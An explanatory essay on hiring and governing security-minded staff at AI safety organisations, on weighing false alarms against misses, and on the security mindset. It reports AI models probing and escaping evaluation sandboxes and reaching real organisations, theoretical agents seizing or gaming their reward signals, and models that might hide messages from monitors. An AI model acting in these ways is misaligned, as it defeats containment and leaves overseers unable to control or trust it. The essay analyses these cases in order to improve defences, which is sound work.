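# Recruiting and governing security-minded staff in safety organisations, and weighing caution against complacency

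## The two errors a safety organisation can make

A safety organisation is a laboratory, evaluator, institute or operator whose work could cause severe harm if it went wrong, or whose task is to prevent such harm. These organisations rely on staff who habitually look for ways a system could fail. They have to find such people, ensure their loyalty, train them and decide how much power to give them. They also have to decide how much caution is enough, since every stoppage does some harm, as does every accident.

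AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and run them internally before the public can use them. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that safeguards are often missing at that stage (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). AI evaluators, such as the independent nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), test the models for dangerous abilities. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that AISI, a government body, has no power to approve or ban anything. Research institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of AI more capable than people, operate no dangerous machinery, but they might need to contain an idea. Older cases include naval reactor programmes, which run nuclear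 reactors aboard submarines with the crew living alongside, and high-containment laboratories, which study lethal pathogens behind airlocks and filtered air.

Researchers disagree about how much the older cases can teach the newer ones. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI with past industrial disasters and think the lessons carry over. They see safety as a property of the whole system of people, incentives, procedures and machines, in which an accident can happen even when every component works to specification. They criticise AI safety researchers for treating the technology as so alien that safety science has to start from scratch. Their view seems right about organisations, since deadlines put much the same pressure on a reactor crew as on an AI evaluation team. It is less obviously right about the hazard, because an AI system, unlike a reactor, may look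 for weaknesses in its own safeguards.

### Safety, security and a hazard that searches

In engineering, safety means protection against accidental harm, and security means protection against harm by an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes it again, and if noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for her version. Alice instead needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that she shares with Bob.

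A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that behaves well in traffic but that a hacker could take over remotely, and a medical AI that keeps its records private but has built-in biases that harm patients.

Institutions use the words "safety" and "security" more loosely. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government's founding document for the institute, put both in its remit, and the government later renamed the body the AI Security Institute.

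Advanced AI makes the line between safety and security hard to draw even when the terms are used carefully. Lin and colleagues sort risks by intent. They class a model with misaligned objectives (goals that differ from what its makers wanted) as a safety risk because nobody set out to do harm, and the adversaries they list are people: hackers, criminals, state agents and malicious insiders. But OpenAI has described a model, tested internally, that often kept trying when it ran into the limits of its sandbox, the closed software environment in which it worked. Its attempts included ways to act outside the sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

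Nobody attacked OpenAI in that incident, so judged by intent, this is a safety problem. But safety engineers' usual methods are designed for hazards that hit a weak spot only by chance, at a rate engineers can estimate. A persistent search will find the weak spot. The model's motive therefore matters less to whoever builds the test environment than whether the model will search for weak spots. If it will, the environment has to be secure enough to withstand a deliberate attacker. Intent still matters afterwards, when someone has to choose a remedy, because a developer can retrain a model but not an outside attacker.

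### An evaluation that nobody has checked

A team is about to evaluate a capable model on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information. An outside contractor built the environment. Everyone on the team believes it has no route to the internet, and the model has been told so in its instructions, but nobody has checked.

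The team has also switched off some of the model's usual safeguards, as evaluators ordinarily do to find out what a model can do without them. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the same reason for testing with some safety filters disabled. Safety therefore depends heavily on the network being isolated, and the sentence in the instructions adds no barrier of its own. In *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns organisations against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, and advises them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its network access. The example is realistic, since both Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a disclosure by OpenAI describe models that reached the internet from environments that supposedly had no connection.

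The team can start the run or hold it until someone has tested the network. Since the environment may or may not have an open route, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The route to the internet is open | There is no route |
|---|---|---|
| **The team starts** | Miss | Correct start |
| **The team holds the run** | Correct stop | False alarm |

A miss is going ahead when the danger is real, and a false alarm is stopping or delaying when it is not. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* applies the theory to a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. Cycling into the rain is a miss, and driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm.

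Which of the four outcomes occurs depends on the team's decision and the facts, not on how well the team reasoned. A team that holds the run for good reasons and then finds no route has raised a false alarm, even though its decision was sensible. Starting the run without thinking still counts as a correct start if the network happens to be sealed. A single outcome is therefore poor evidence about an organisation, and it is fairer to judge the standard it applies over many decisions.

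Excess caution is a standard so strict that its false alarms do more harm than the misses it prevents would have done. A rule that no evaluation may begin while any member of staff can still imagine a way out would probably qualify, because somebody can always imagine one. Complacency is the opposite error, a standard so lax that the misses it allows do more harm than the extra false alarms of a stricter one would. The team in the example follows a lax rule of this kind, perhaps without having chosen it, by starting unless somebody has shown that the route is open. An organisation can make both errors at once in different departments, for example by requiring three signatures for a visitor's badge and none for a network configuration.

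Signal detection theory makes the idea of a standard exact. Imagine that the evidence of danger lies along a single scale, as *Beyond detection rate* sets it out in a short primer. Dangerous cases tend to sit higher on the scale than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The observer picks a point, the criterion, and treats everything above it as dangerous. The criterion is adjustable, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of what people notice while attending to something else, separates it from the observer's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell the two groups apart. With bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is

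d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of real dangers at which the team stops, F is the share of harmless cases at which it stops, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve.

An invented example shows why the separation is useful. A team with a d′ of 1 that sets its criterion midway between the two groups will stop for 69 per cent of real dangers and 31 per cent of harmless cases. If an accident elsewhere frightens the team into lowering its criterion by one standard deviation, it will stop for 93 per cent of real dangers but also for 69 per cent of harmless cases. If the team instead gets better at telling the two groups apart, for instance by testing the network from the inside before each run, and raises its d′ to 2, it can stop for 93 per cent of real dangers while still stopping for only 31 per cent of harmless cases.

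Much of the disagreement over whether an organisation is too careful or too careless is about the criterion, which is how much evidence of danger it requires before acting. The right criterion depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each error would do. Sensitivity, the ability to tell real dangers from false alarms, depends on the staff's skill and the checks available to them, and raising it can reduce one error without increasing the other.

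### Why one error is easier to see

A safety organisation usually has more trouble identifying its errors than a psychologist running a detection experiment or the commuter. The psychologist knows on every trial whether there was a signal, so she can count both kinds of error, and the commuter knows by evening whether it rained, whichever way he travelled.

If the team in the example starts the run with an open route and the model gets out, there will be an accident with a date, a victim and log files, and someone will hold an inquiry into who should have checked. If the team holds back the run and there was no route, the evaluation happens late or never. The team may know that it lost a week, but it cannot know what it would have learned in that time, and nobody holds an inquiry into the loss. Often nobody can tell that the alarm was false. An organisation that cancels a project without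 investigating further never discovers whether the danger was real, so from the outside its mistaken stops look just like its justified ones.

Stopping work can still cause large losses. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security in its research clusters and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident of its own and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most evaluation activity around the start of October. Both organisations were responding to real danger, but a false alarm of the same length would have caused about the same losses. In AISI's case, the lost work would have been safety work, because pausing tests delays finding out what the next model can do. Those missing results would not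 be recorded anywhere, although the lost engineering hours could be counted.

People get blamed for accidents and hardly ever for work that never happened. After a serious accident, this imbalance probably does make organisations too cautious. Before the first accident, they can easily be pulled towards too little caution, because the people in the room have a deadline and would feel a delay this week, while an accident is only a possibility.

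Most misses do no harm, but only by luck, and the accidents that do happen can go unnoticed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six that had led to break-ins at real organisations. If even a small fraction of the other runs had an open route to the internet, those were harmless misses. The six went unnoticed for up to three months, until Anthropic looked for them, and the two victims it could reach had detected nothing.

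A lax standard can survive for a long time because organisations come to accept a degraded state as normal when it has no immediate visible consequences. Kroll and colleagues call this "normalization of deviance", a term they take from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. To the team in the example, each earlier run that started without a network check and ended without a visible problem would have felt like evidence that the check was unnecessary. That evidence was very weak, because a complacent organisation that had been lucky so far would have the same clean record as a careful one.

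Other people make most of the important decisions before the team starts the run. They chose these engineers over others who might have asked about the network, vetted them, and either trained them to doubt a contractor's assurance or left them to trust it. Managers decided whether a junior engineer's worry can delay the schedule. The quality of the containment depends on who built it and how much authority they had to insist on testing it.

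The same two errors can occur at each of these steps. A vetting office raises a false alarm when it turns away an honest applicant, and makes a miss when it clears an insider who means harm. If open routes are rare, an engineer who says "wait" will usually be wrong about the particular danger. Whether anyone listens to her the next time depends on how the organisation weighs the lost time against the accident that did not happen. Kroll and colleagues state that a junior person's override holds only if the organisation has already decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe.

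## What the security mindset is

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could fail, or how somebody could make it fail, and of distrusting the assumptions on which its safety rests. An engineer shows it when she asks whether the test environment really has no route to the internet, even though her colleagues have accepted the contractor's assurance. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier contrasts security people, who ask how to make a thing fail, with engineers, who ask how to make it work.

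Schneier's example is an ant farm, a toy that Uncle Milton Industries has sold to children since 1956. He and a friend once opened one and found no ants, only a card for the buyer to send in with an address where the company could post some. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address on the card. The friend was picturing the intended customer, a child who wants ants. But nobody checks that the person who fills in the card is the one who wants the ants, and the scheme works as intended only if that is true.

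A student's report that Schneier liked has the same pattern. She had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant her last name. Most customers would be pleased with the quick service, but she wondered whether anyone who knew her name could have taken the car. As Schneier describes it, the security mindset lies in noticing that question, while working out whether the dealer's insurance would cover the loss takes knowledge of the trade.

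Several commenters on the essay objected that good engineers study failure too. One gave the example of a bolt joining two expensive castings. A careful engineer may choose a weaker bolt so that it breaks under strain and the castings survive. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, offered a better version of Schneier's contrast, in which engineers mostly study failures that nobody intends, such as a flood softening the soil under a building, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan added that unintended failures are often far more common, so in practice the engineer may be the better person to listen to.

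Other writers use the term more loosely. *Fostering a cyber security mindset* (2017) calls for research on how ordinary computer users could build security into their everyday choices. That is a worthwhile aim, but it is much easier for a user to choose links and passwords carefully than for an engineer to find the flaw in a design that all her colleagues believe in.

### Why a search changes the problem

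Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took up the idea in MIRI's 2017 *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional conversation between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Coral begins with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, and so can receive 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of those inputs make it misbehave, the program would run for more than 10²²⁹⁰ seconds on average before it met a bad one, at a billion random inputs a second, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But someone who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly.

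Neither ordinary testing nor years of use by well-meaning customers would reveal the flaw. Amber concludes that security is hard because the enemy may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral partly agrees, but thinks the enemy matters less than the fact that some process is selecting for the rare states in which the system misbehaves, and can reach states the designer never imagined. If there were no such states, the attacker's intelligence would make no difference.

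Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on an explanatory website about mathematics and AI alignment, puts the difference in terms borrowed loosely from logic. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands up. A security designer has to find one design against which every possible attack fails:

bridge: there is a design d such that d stands

security: there is a design d such that, for every attack a, a fails against d

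The condition "for every attack" makes the second task harder to do and makes it harder to know when it is done. A hundred failed attacks are some evidence that a design is secure, but the next one may still succeed. Cryptographers therefore presume that a new scheme is broken until it has survived years of attack by other people, whereas most bridges that competent engineers design in good faith turn out fairly well.

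### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Yudkowsky divides people into roughly three levels. He calls those at the lowest level happy innocents. They imagine how their system will work and can't think of a plausible way it could fail, even when asked. Coral's example is an amateur who invents a cipher that combines his data with a repeated password, which an expert can easily break. When asked what could go wrong, he answers that a user might lose the password, and then nobody could ever recover the data because the cipher is so strong.

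The next level is ordinary paranoia, Yudkowsky's name for imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. Many good programmers can do this. He places a rarer skill above it, tentatively named "deep security", which means designing a system so that its safety rests on a few stated, checkable assumptions, whatever the attack. Someone with this skill worries that a step in her own reasoning is wrong.

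MIRI's dialogue explains the difference with the example of a password file. The simplest way for a computer to check passwords at login is to keep a list of everyone's password, but anyone who reads that list can then log in as any user.

An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file and moves it to a specially protected part of the disk. Coral is uneasy because this assumes that nobody can read that part of the disk. The code that guards it may have more bugs than other code because it runs less often, or there may be a way to read the disk that bypasses that code.

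Amber then proposes to encrypt the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file whenever it checks a password, so it must store the key, and a thief can steal that too. Amber replies that the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't encrypt the key with a second key, hide that one somewhere else, and so on up to seven keys.

Seven keys would be a great improvement only if a thief had to find each one separately. If he had a 1 in 10 chance of finding each key, independently of the others, he would find all seven once in 10 million tries. But a thief who has the encrypted file and the first key can probably read the whole disk, including the other keys. If the chance of a bug that allows this is 1 in 100, his overall chance is at least 1 in 100 however many keys there are. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several safeguards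 at once. The extra keys may also do harm, because hiding them takes more code, and the bug may be in that code.

Arbital gives a historical example of an added part that weakened a system. The German Enigma cipher machine scrambled each letter by passing it through three wheels. Its designers added a reflector that sent the letter back through the wheels. This made the machine more complicated, but it also meant that no letter was ever encrypted as itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful.

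Coral's own answer is to stop storing passwords. The computer instead stores a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file gets only the hashes. He can't log in by typing one, because the computer would hash it again and get a different value. He also can't get the computer to decrypt the passwords, because it has no way to do so.

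The designer still keeps the file hard to read, in case somebody finds a weakness in the hash, but this is now the second line of defence. She also adds a salt, a different random string for each password, before hashing, so that two users with the same password have different hashes and a thief can't test one guess against every account at once.

### Writing down the assumptions

Hashing doesn't protect a user whose password is "password". In MIRI's dialogue, Coral suggests a way to find out what else the design depends on, though she is only guessing that it works as training. The designer writes down her reasons for believing the system is safe, then rewrites each one until it states a plain fact and no longer mentions success or failure. Coral would replace the hope that "nobody can guess the password" with the beliefs that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as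 hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

Coral supports the second belief separately, with three reasons: the system rejects guesses that come less than a second apart, no attacker keeps going for a month, and no attacker opens as many as 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections would allow about 780 billion guesses. A trillion guesses against 2⁵⁰ possibilities would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given password.

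But all three reasons are about the login page. A thief who has stolen the file can test guesses on his own computer, where no such limits apply. At a billion guesses a second, he would try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in 13 days. So hashing makes a stolen file much less useful to him but not useless, and the remaining protection depends on how strong the passwords are and how slow the hash is to compute. The exercise is good at exposing this kind of gap because "the system rejects guesses less than a second apart" plainly doesn't apply to a thief who is no longer using the system, while "nobody can guess the password" sounds just as true after a theft as before it.

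The evaluation team could do the same with the sentence "the environment is isolated". An ordinary paranoid would list the routes by which a model might reach the internet and block each one. A deeper thinker would ask what physical facts make the sentence true, and might prefer to run the model on machines with no cable or radio link to the outside. The team could check that by looking, and would depend much less on having thought of every route through the software.

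This changes the choice between misses and false alarms. If the team guards against particular attacks, it has to judge repeatedly whether an odd event is dangerous, and it will sometimes miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. If the design makes the event harmless, a wrong judgment doesn't matter. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, assuming that replies went nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A very careful company might have foreseen this, but refusing on principle to use an address it didn't control would have protected it even if it hadn't.

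Yudkowsky acknowledges that deep security slows development and limits what a system can do. In his sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral estimates that building a new kind of system securely takes at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less, and calls this very optimistic. She also says that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't check that much code. She still thinks simpler precautions, such as extra barriers, are often worth having, provided that they don't make the whole system harder to understand and that nobody mistakes several weak barriers for strong security.

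### Why the deeper skill is hard to see

Yudkowsky thinks deep security is rarer than ordinary paranoia because it requires people to examine their own reasoning as well as the system and its attackers. He also thinks it is largely separate from general intelligence and programming ability, so a brilliant engineer may lack it. His main evidence in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is how insecure the internet is. He argues that it would look very different if many people in charge of technology companies had the skill or could recognise it in others.

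He points to websites that require passwords to mix capitals, small letters, digits and punctuation. These sites accept "Password1!", which is easy to guess, and reject a string of four unrelated words, which is much harder to guess. Customers and investors are still impressed, because a rule that annoys them looks like a sign of care. Someone who understood passwords would see that the designer had copied the rule without thinking it through. Coral compares this to the investor Paul Graham's remark that people with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack it and so can't tell whom to hire. An organisation that lacks the security mindset will have the same trouble judging candidates for a security post.

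The state of the internet is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. Companies may leave their systems insecure because they don't understand security, or because they understand it but don't think it is worth the money. The first reader to comment on the sequel had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy and suspected the latter. Banks accept some fraud losses each year and reimburse their customers, and it isn't obvious that this is a mistake. Another reader described a medical-equipment company that put an ordinary development manager in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hackers' conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire good people. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that an outsider can slowly learn to recognise the skill.

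The logistic success curve in the title is a claim about when advice is worth giving. Amber has invested in a company planning to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, has no plan for security and dislikes hearing about it. Amber hopes a little tactful advice might raise the chance of a secure product from nothing to 10 per cent. Coral replies that advice multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Mr Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice multiplies his odds of success by five, the odds against him are still 200,000 to 1.

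For a chance of success p, the odds are p/(1 − p). Multiplying the odds by five raises a project's chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per cent, from 15 to 47 per cent, or from 90 to 98 per cent. The same advice therefore helps most when a project's chance of success is already in the middle range. The curve is named for its S shape, which is flat at both ends and steep between them.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show where on the curve a project stands, and Coral's million to one is an invented figure. The argument also treats security as something a project either achieves or doesn't, but the consultant's banks lose a little all the time and survive. Coral partly accepts this later in the conversation. She says it is sensible to fix bugs as they turn up if the software can't destroy anything important, and asks whether the drones carry only as much cash as the company could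 afford to repay and whether someone reconciles paper receipts every day.

So her case depends on whether there is a limit to the loss and whether anyone would notice it in time. AI evaluations have already done badly at noticing. The six evaluation runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations went undetected for up to three months.

### What practitioners say about themselves

Schneier and Yudkowsky both write from their own experience and that of people they know, whereas Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) conducted an interview study, *The security mindset*. The researchers noted that some employers want to hire people with the mindset and others are trying to cultivate it, although it has no common definition and little is known about it. They interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who identified strongly with a minimal description of the mindset drawn from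 earlier writing. They then used thematic analysis, which involves finding and grouping ideas that recur across interviews.

In one account, the security mindset has three connected parts. Monitoring is watching for things that look wrong. Investigating is following up an anomaly to see whether it reveals a real flaw. Evaluating is judging how much the flaw matters in its wider setting. A student collecting her car from a dealership did all three. She noticed how easily she had got it back, worked out how a thief could use that, and asked whether it made sense for the dealer to be so lax.

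Schoenmakers and colleagues count judging which anomalies matter as part of the mindset. Schneier limits the mindset to noticing and questioning, and treats the dealer's likely losses as a separate matter of trade knowledge. The broader version is probably the better guide for a safety organisation, because someone who notices every anomaly but can't tell which ones matter will raise many false alarms. However, all three parts of Schoenmakers and colleagues' account concern finding flaws in a system that already exists. None describes the skill Yudkowsky cares about most, which is getting from hiding a password file to not storing passwords.

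All the study's participants already believed they had the mindset, and the researchers had given them a description of it to agree with, which may account for some of the agreement among them. The study had no comparison group, and an accountant or a bridge inspector might describe noticing, following up and weighing anomalies in much the same words. One reader of Schneier's essay suspected this when he wrote that people in many jobs think this way. Interviews also can't establish that people with the mindset are better at finding flaws, which would require a test. The participants did mention disadvantages as well as advantages, including strain on their mental health and relationships, so they weren't simply promoting themselves.

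### One attitude or several

There is little evidence that a single attitude lets a person think like an attacker, as the term "the security mindset" implies. The security field adopted the idea as a shared way of speaking, but that doesn't show it is true, since ideas can also spread through a profession because they flatter its members.

The alternative is to describe several attitudes and match them to the jobs people do as a system moves from design to use. Whoever writes the requirements has to be suspicious of what the client has left unsaid. A designer has to dislike unnecessary assumptions, a tester has to enjoy breaking things, and the person who watches the running system has to be patient with thousands of dull log entries and willing to look into the odd one. Someone can be excellent at one of these and poor at another, and a course could train each separately.

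Some of the evidence fits this view better than the idea of a single mindset. Emmett Shear, a programmer responsible for both building and securing the product of a company he had founded, commented under Schneier's essay that he couldn't do both on the same day and that trying gave him a headache. Schoenmakers and colleagues found that the three parts they identified develop in different ways, which would be surprising if the parts were one trait. Yudkowsky himself splits the mindset in two and thinks many people have only the easier half.

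A general habit of suspicion still has some value, because accidents often happen where one job ends and the next begins. In the unchecked evaluation, the contractor built the environment and the team ran the test. Each could have done its own job carefully while nobody checked the connection between them. An engineer with a strong sense of her role might think the network was the contractor's responsibility, while one with a general habit of suspicion would be more likely to ask about it.

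The disagreement is about whether people who are good at one of these tasks tend to be good at the others. Somebody could measure this, for instance by giving the same people a system to attack, a system to design and a week of logs to read. Until someone does, organisations would be safer assuming that the skills are separate. If they are, an organisation that selects staff by how cleverly they break things may end up with good testers but nobody who can design a system.

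### Whether the mindset carries over to AI

In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the character Coral suggests that the same kind of caution may be necessary beyond password security, wherever people want a complex system to stay reliable under strong optimisation pressure from outside or within. An advanced AI would create such pressure from within, since it searches for ways to achieve its aims.

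Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI acts to maximise a number it receives through a reward channel. Hutter imagined that its makers would control this number and so train AIXI to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get a higher number by taking control of the channel itself. AIXI would then be doing exactly what it was defined to do, so this would not be a malfunction.

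Another example comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who thought that an AI aiming to compress its sensory data better would take up science and art. Both help to compress data because they reveal patterns. But the AI could score far higher by building devices that encrypt an endless string of zeros, so that it looks like random noise, and then reveal the key, which lets the AI compress the noise to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had thought of a pleasant way to score well and apparently stopped looking. Predicting what an optimiser will do means claiming that every other option scores lower, which has the same form as claiming that every attack will fail.

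Arbital grants that the two cases differ, since an AI that its makers have built correctly won't be an adversary. The objection to applying security thinking to AI goes further. A security engineer faces attackers who exist whatever she does, while an AI developer shapes the system she is worried about. One wrong line in a conventional program can expose everything, but a neural network usually keeps working after small random changes to its weights. AIXI, which would need unlimited computation to run, has a goal by definition and considers every way to reach it. A trained network has whatever tendencies its training gave it, and it need not seek high reward. If so, the examples involving AIXI show the danger of a design that nobody is using.

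The point about random changes is the least convincing part of this. In Coral's kilobyte example, a system is almost perfectly reliable on random input but still fails when somebody chooses the input, and people regularly find prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The point about shaping the system is much stronger. Computer security can't remove the adversary, and Yudkowsky would agree that removing it is the right remedy. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral says designers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something, and shouldn't rely on blocking everything it might find.

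It is still disputed whether the usual training methods produce systems that don't search in this way. The OpenAI model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox is evidence that they sometimes fail to. Its behaviour doesn't show that it had a lasting goal of its own, like AIXI's, because a model that has learnt to persist with a task may treat a barrier as just another difficulty.

The security mindset carries over almost unchanged to the systems around a neural network, such as the sandbox, the permissions and the connections to other machines. These are conventional software and hardware that fail in conventional ways, however the network learns. Yudkowsky's own proposals for AI are largely safeguards of this kind. He once discussed an AI that might improve itself overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought such rapid progress unlikely, and Yudkowsky answered that the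 design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it. It should also wait for an operator to approve a new ability before using it, so that nobody has to press a stop button in time. Both rules assume that the measurement is accurate, but engineers can test that.

Deep security requires a short list of plain facts from which safety follows, and nobody can yet write one for a large trained model. Yudkowsky tries in MIRI's dialogue, with a statement about which networks a training method can and cannot reach, but admits that it still contains too much wishful thinking. Developers who look for bad behaviour and train it away case by case are practising ordinary paranoia. That may be the best anyone can do at present, but it is a reason to trust barriers outside the model more than its training.

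High-reliability engineering, used for spacecraft and other machines that have to work the first time, offers a different model because its practitioners aren't usually defending against an enemy. Arbital cites NASA's software practice as an example of treating any unexpected behaviour as a major bug. OpenBSD's developers treat crashes the same way. A crash proves that the code does something its developers believed it couldn't do, so they no longer know what else it might do, even though the crash may seem less serious than a theft of data.

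Much of the rest of that tradition is harder to apply to AI. Engineers who build valves know what a valve should do, and they can test thousands to estimate how often one will stick. Nobody has specified as exactly what a general-purpose AI model should do in every situation, and a failure rate from ordinary use is little evidence of how a system will behave when it is searching for the exception. The rule about unexpected behaviour needs neither an exact specification nor a failure rate. An evaluation team could decide tomorrow to stop a run whenever it sees traffic it can't explain, however harmless the traffic looks, and to resume only once somebody has explained it. The team would lose some hours investigating log entries that turned out to be unimportant.

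## Finding and choosing the people

A rule about unexplained traffic only works if someone on the team reads the logs and won't explain away an odd entry. An organisation has to hire or train that person, and hiring can fail before anyone applies if the organisation hasn't worked out what job it wants done.

### Four jobs and two pictures of the enemy

Jobs with "security" or "safety" in the title cover at least four kinds of work at an AI developer or evaluator. A security engineer builds and defends networks, machines and permissions, and should know whether the contractor's test environment is really sealed. An insider-risk investigator looks for staff who misuse their access or are under outside pressure to do so. A safety researcher studies whether a model will do what its makers intend. An evaluator designs and runs tests of what a model can do, such as the capture-the-flag challenge.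 Developers also want specialists from outside computing. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) describes an Anthropic vacancy for someone with a doctorate in chemistry or a similar subject who knows about explosives or chemical weapons.

Insider-risk and threat-intelligence jobs suit different people. Anthropic wants its insider-risk investigators to follow up technical alerts, search security logs and hold sensitive interviews with colleagues, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' job ads. Its threat-intelligence engineers, who track hostile groups outside the company, need at least five years' experience, demonstrable knowledge of a particular state or criminal hacking group, and good Python. A tactful interviewer who does well in the first job could be unsuited to the second. An employer that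 advertises only for "a security person" will end up comparing candidates who couldn't do each other's work.

Security professionals and AI safety researchers also tend to start from different threat models, meaning descriptions of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Security professionals usually think of human attackers, such as a foreign agency stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or an employee copying files to a personal account. Safety researchers often worry about the model itself. *AI security*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains that a misaligned model might be a different sort of attacker because it could have wider access to internal systems than any single employee, act faster than people can intervene, and hide messages in harmless-looking text that a system built to monitor staff wouldn't catch.

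The two groups also plan for harms of different sizes. According to 80,000 Hours, far fewer security professionals work on worst cases than on the modest harms of current models. Someone trained on frequent, limited losses learns to ask whether a defence is worth its price, as banks do with fraud. That question is a poor guide if one loss could be irreversible. But a safety researcher who has thought hard about deceptive models may never have configured a firewall. In the unchecked evaluation, the security engineer might assume the model will stay where she puts it, like ordinary software. The researcher might design an elaborate monitor for a network that has an open route to the internet.

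80,000 Hours thinks it is easier to teach a security professional about AI than an AI specialist about security, because the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual, while learning to think like an attacker takes years of practice. Its guide offers no data for this and is meant to persuade security professionals to change jobs. The claim is plausible for engineers and investigators, but much less so for safety researchers, who need to know in detail how models learn.

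### Where the candidates come from

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers at small AI safety organisations wanted people who could lead work without much supervision and who cared about the risks of AI. They didn't insist on years in the field, but they looked for applicants who could explain in their own terms why the work mattered and, ideally, had made career choices that reflected this. Organisations with fewer than 50 staff can't match the salaries at large technology companies, so they need people with some other reason to join. BlueDot, which trains people for the field, recommends its own course as a way to show this motivation.

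Choosing people for their convictions has a drawback when their job is to doubt things. If everyone on a team was hired partly for holding the same view of the danger, they may all overlook the same mistake. MIRI came close to acknowledging this in its 2018 appeal for recruits. Nate Soares, who wrote it with colleagues, said that many people who end up agreeing with MIRI at first find its views weird or wrong, then change their minds over months or years of exposure. He acknowledged that this change might come from "false-but-compelling ideas" rather than from MIRI being right. An organisation that recruits people after that kind of exposure will struggle to tell which happened.

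MIRI's own recruitment in 2018 relied on getting to know candidates at length. It invited programmers to four-and-a-half-day workshops on AI risk, run jointly with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist, admitted only people he thought were probably above MIRI's technical bar, a judgement Soares freely called arbitrary. People could also talk to Shlegeris or anyone they knew at MIRI, or apply directly. That summer MIRI also took on 6 interns and 30 summer fellows.

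Soares described the hiring bar as the level of a high-end Google programmer, and said candidates did not need a doctorate, a machine learning background or any research experience. MIRI had previously required a very close match in research taste, but relaxed this once it had work that good engineers could advance. Its decision to keep most research private made recruiting harder because there were fewer chances to try out a collaboration.

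Working alongside someone for several days reveals more than a CV does, but a programming bar tests a skill that Yudkowsky thinks is largely separate from the security mindset. MIRI was mainly hiring researchers, so the bar may have suited its purpose, but another organisation would be unwise to copy it to find people who distrust assumptions. Referral also favours people already in the network. 80,000 Hours describes AI security as a small, densely connected field in which word of good work spreads quickly, but this doesn't help a capable outsider at a hospital or a power company.

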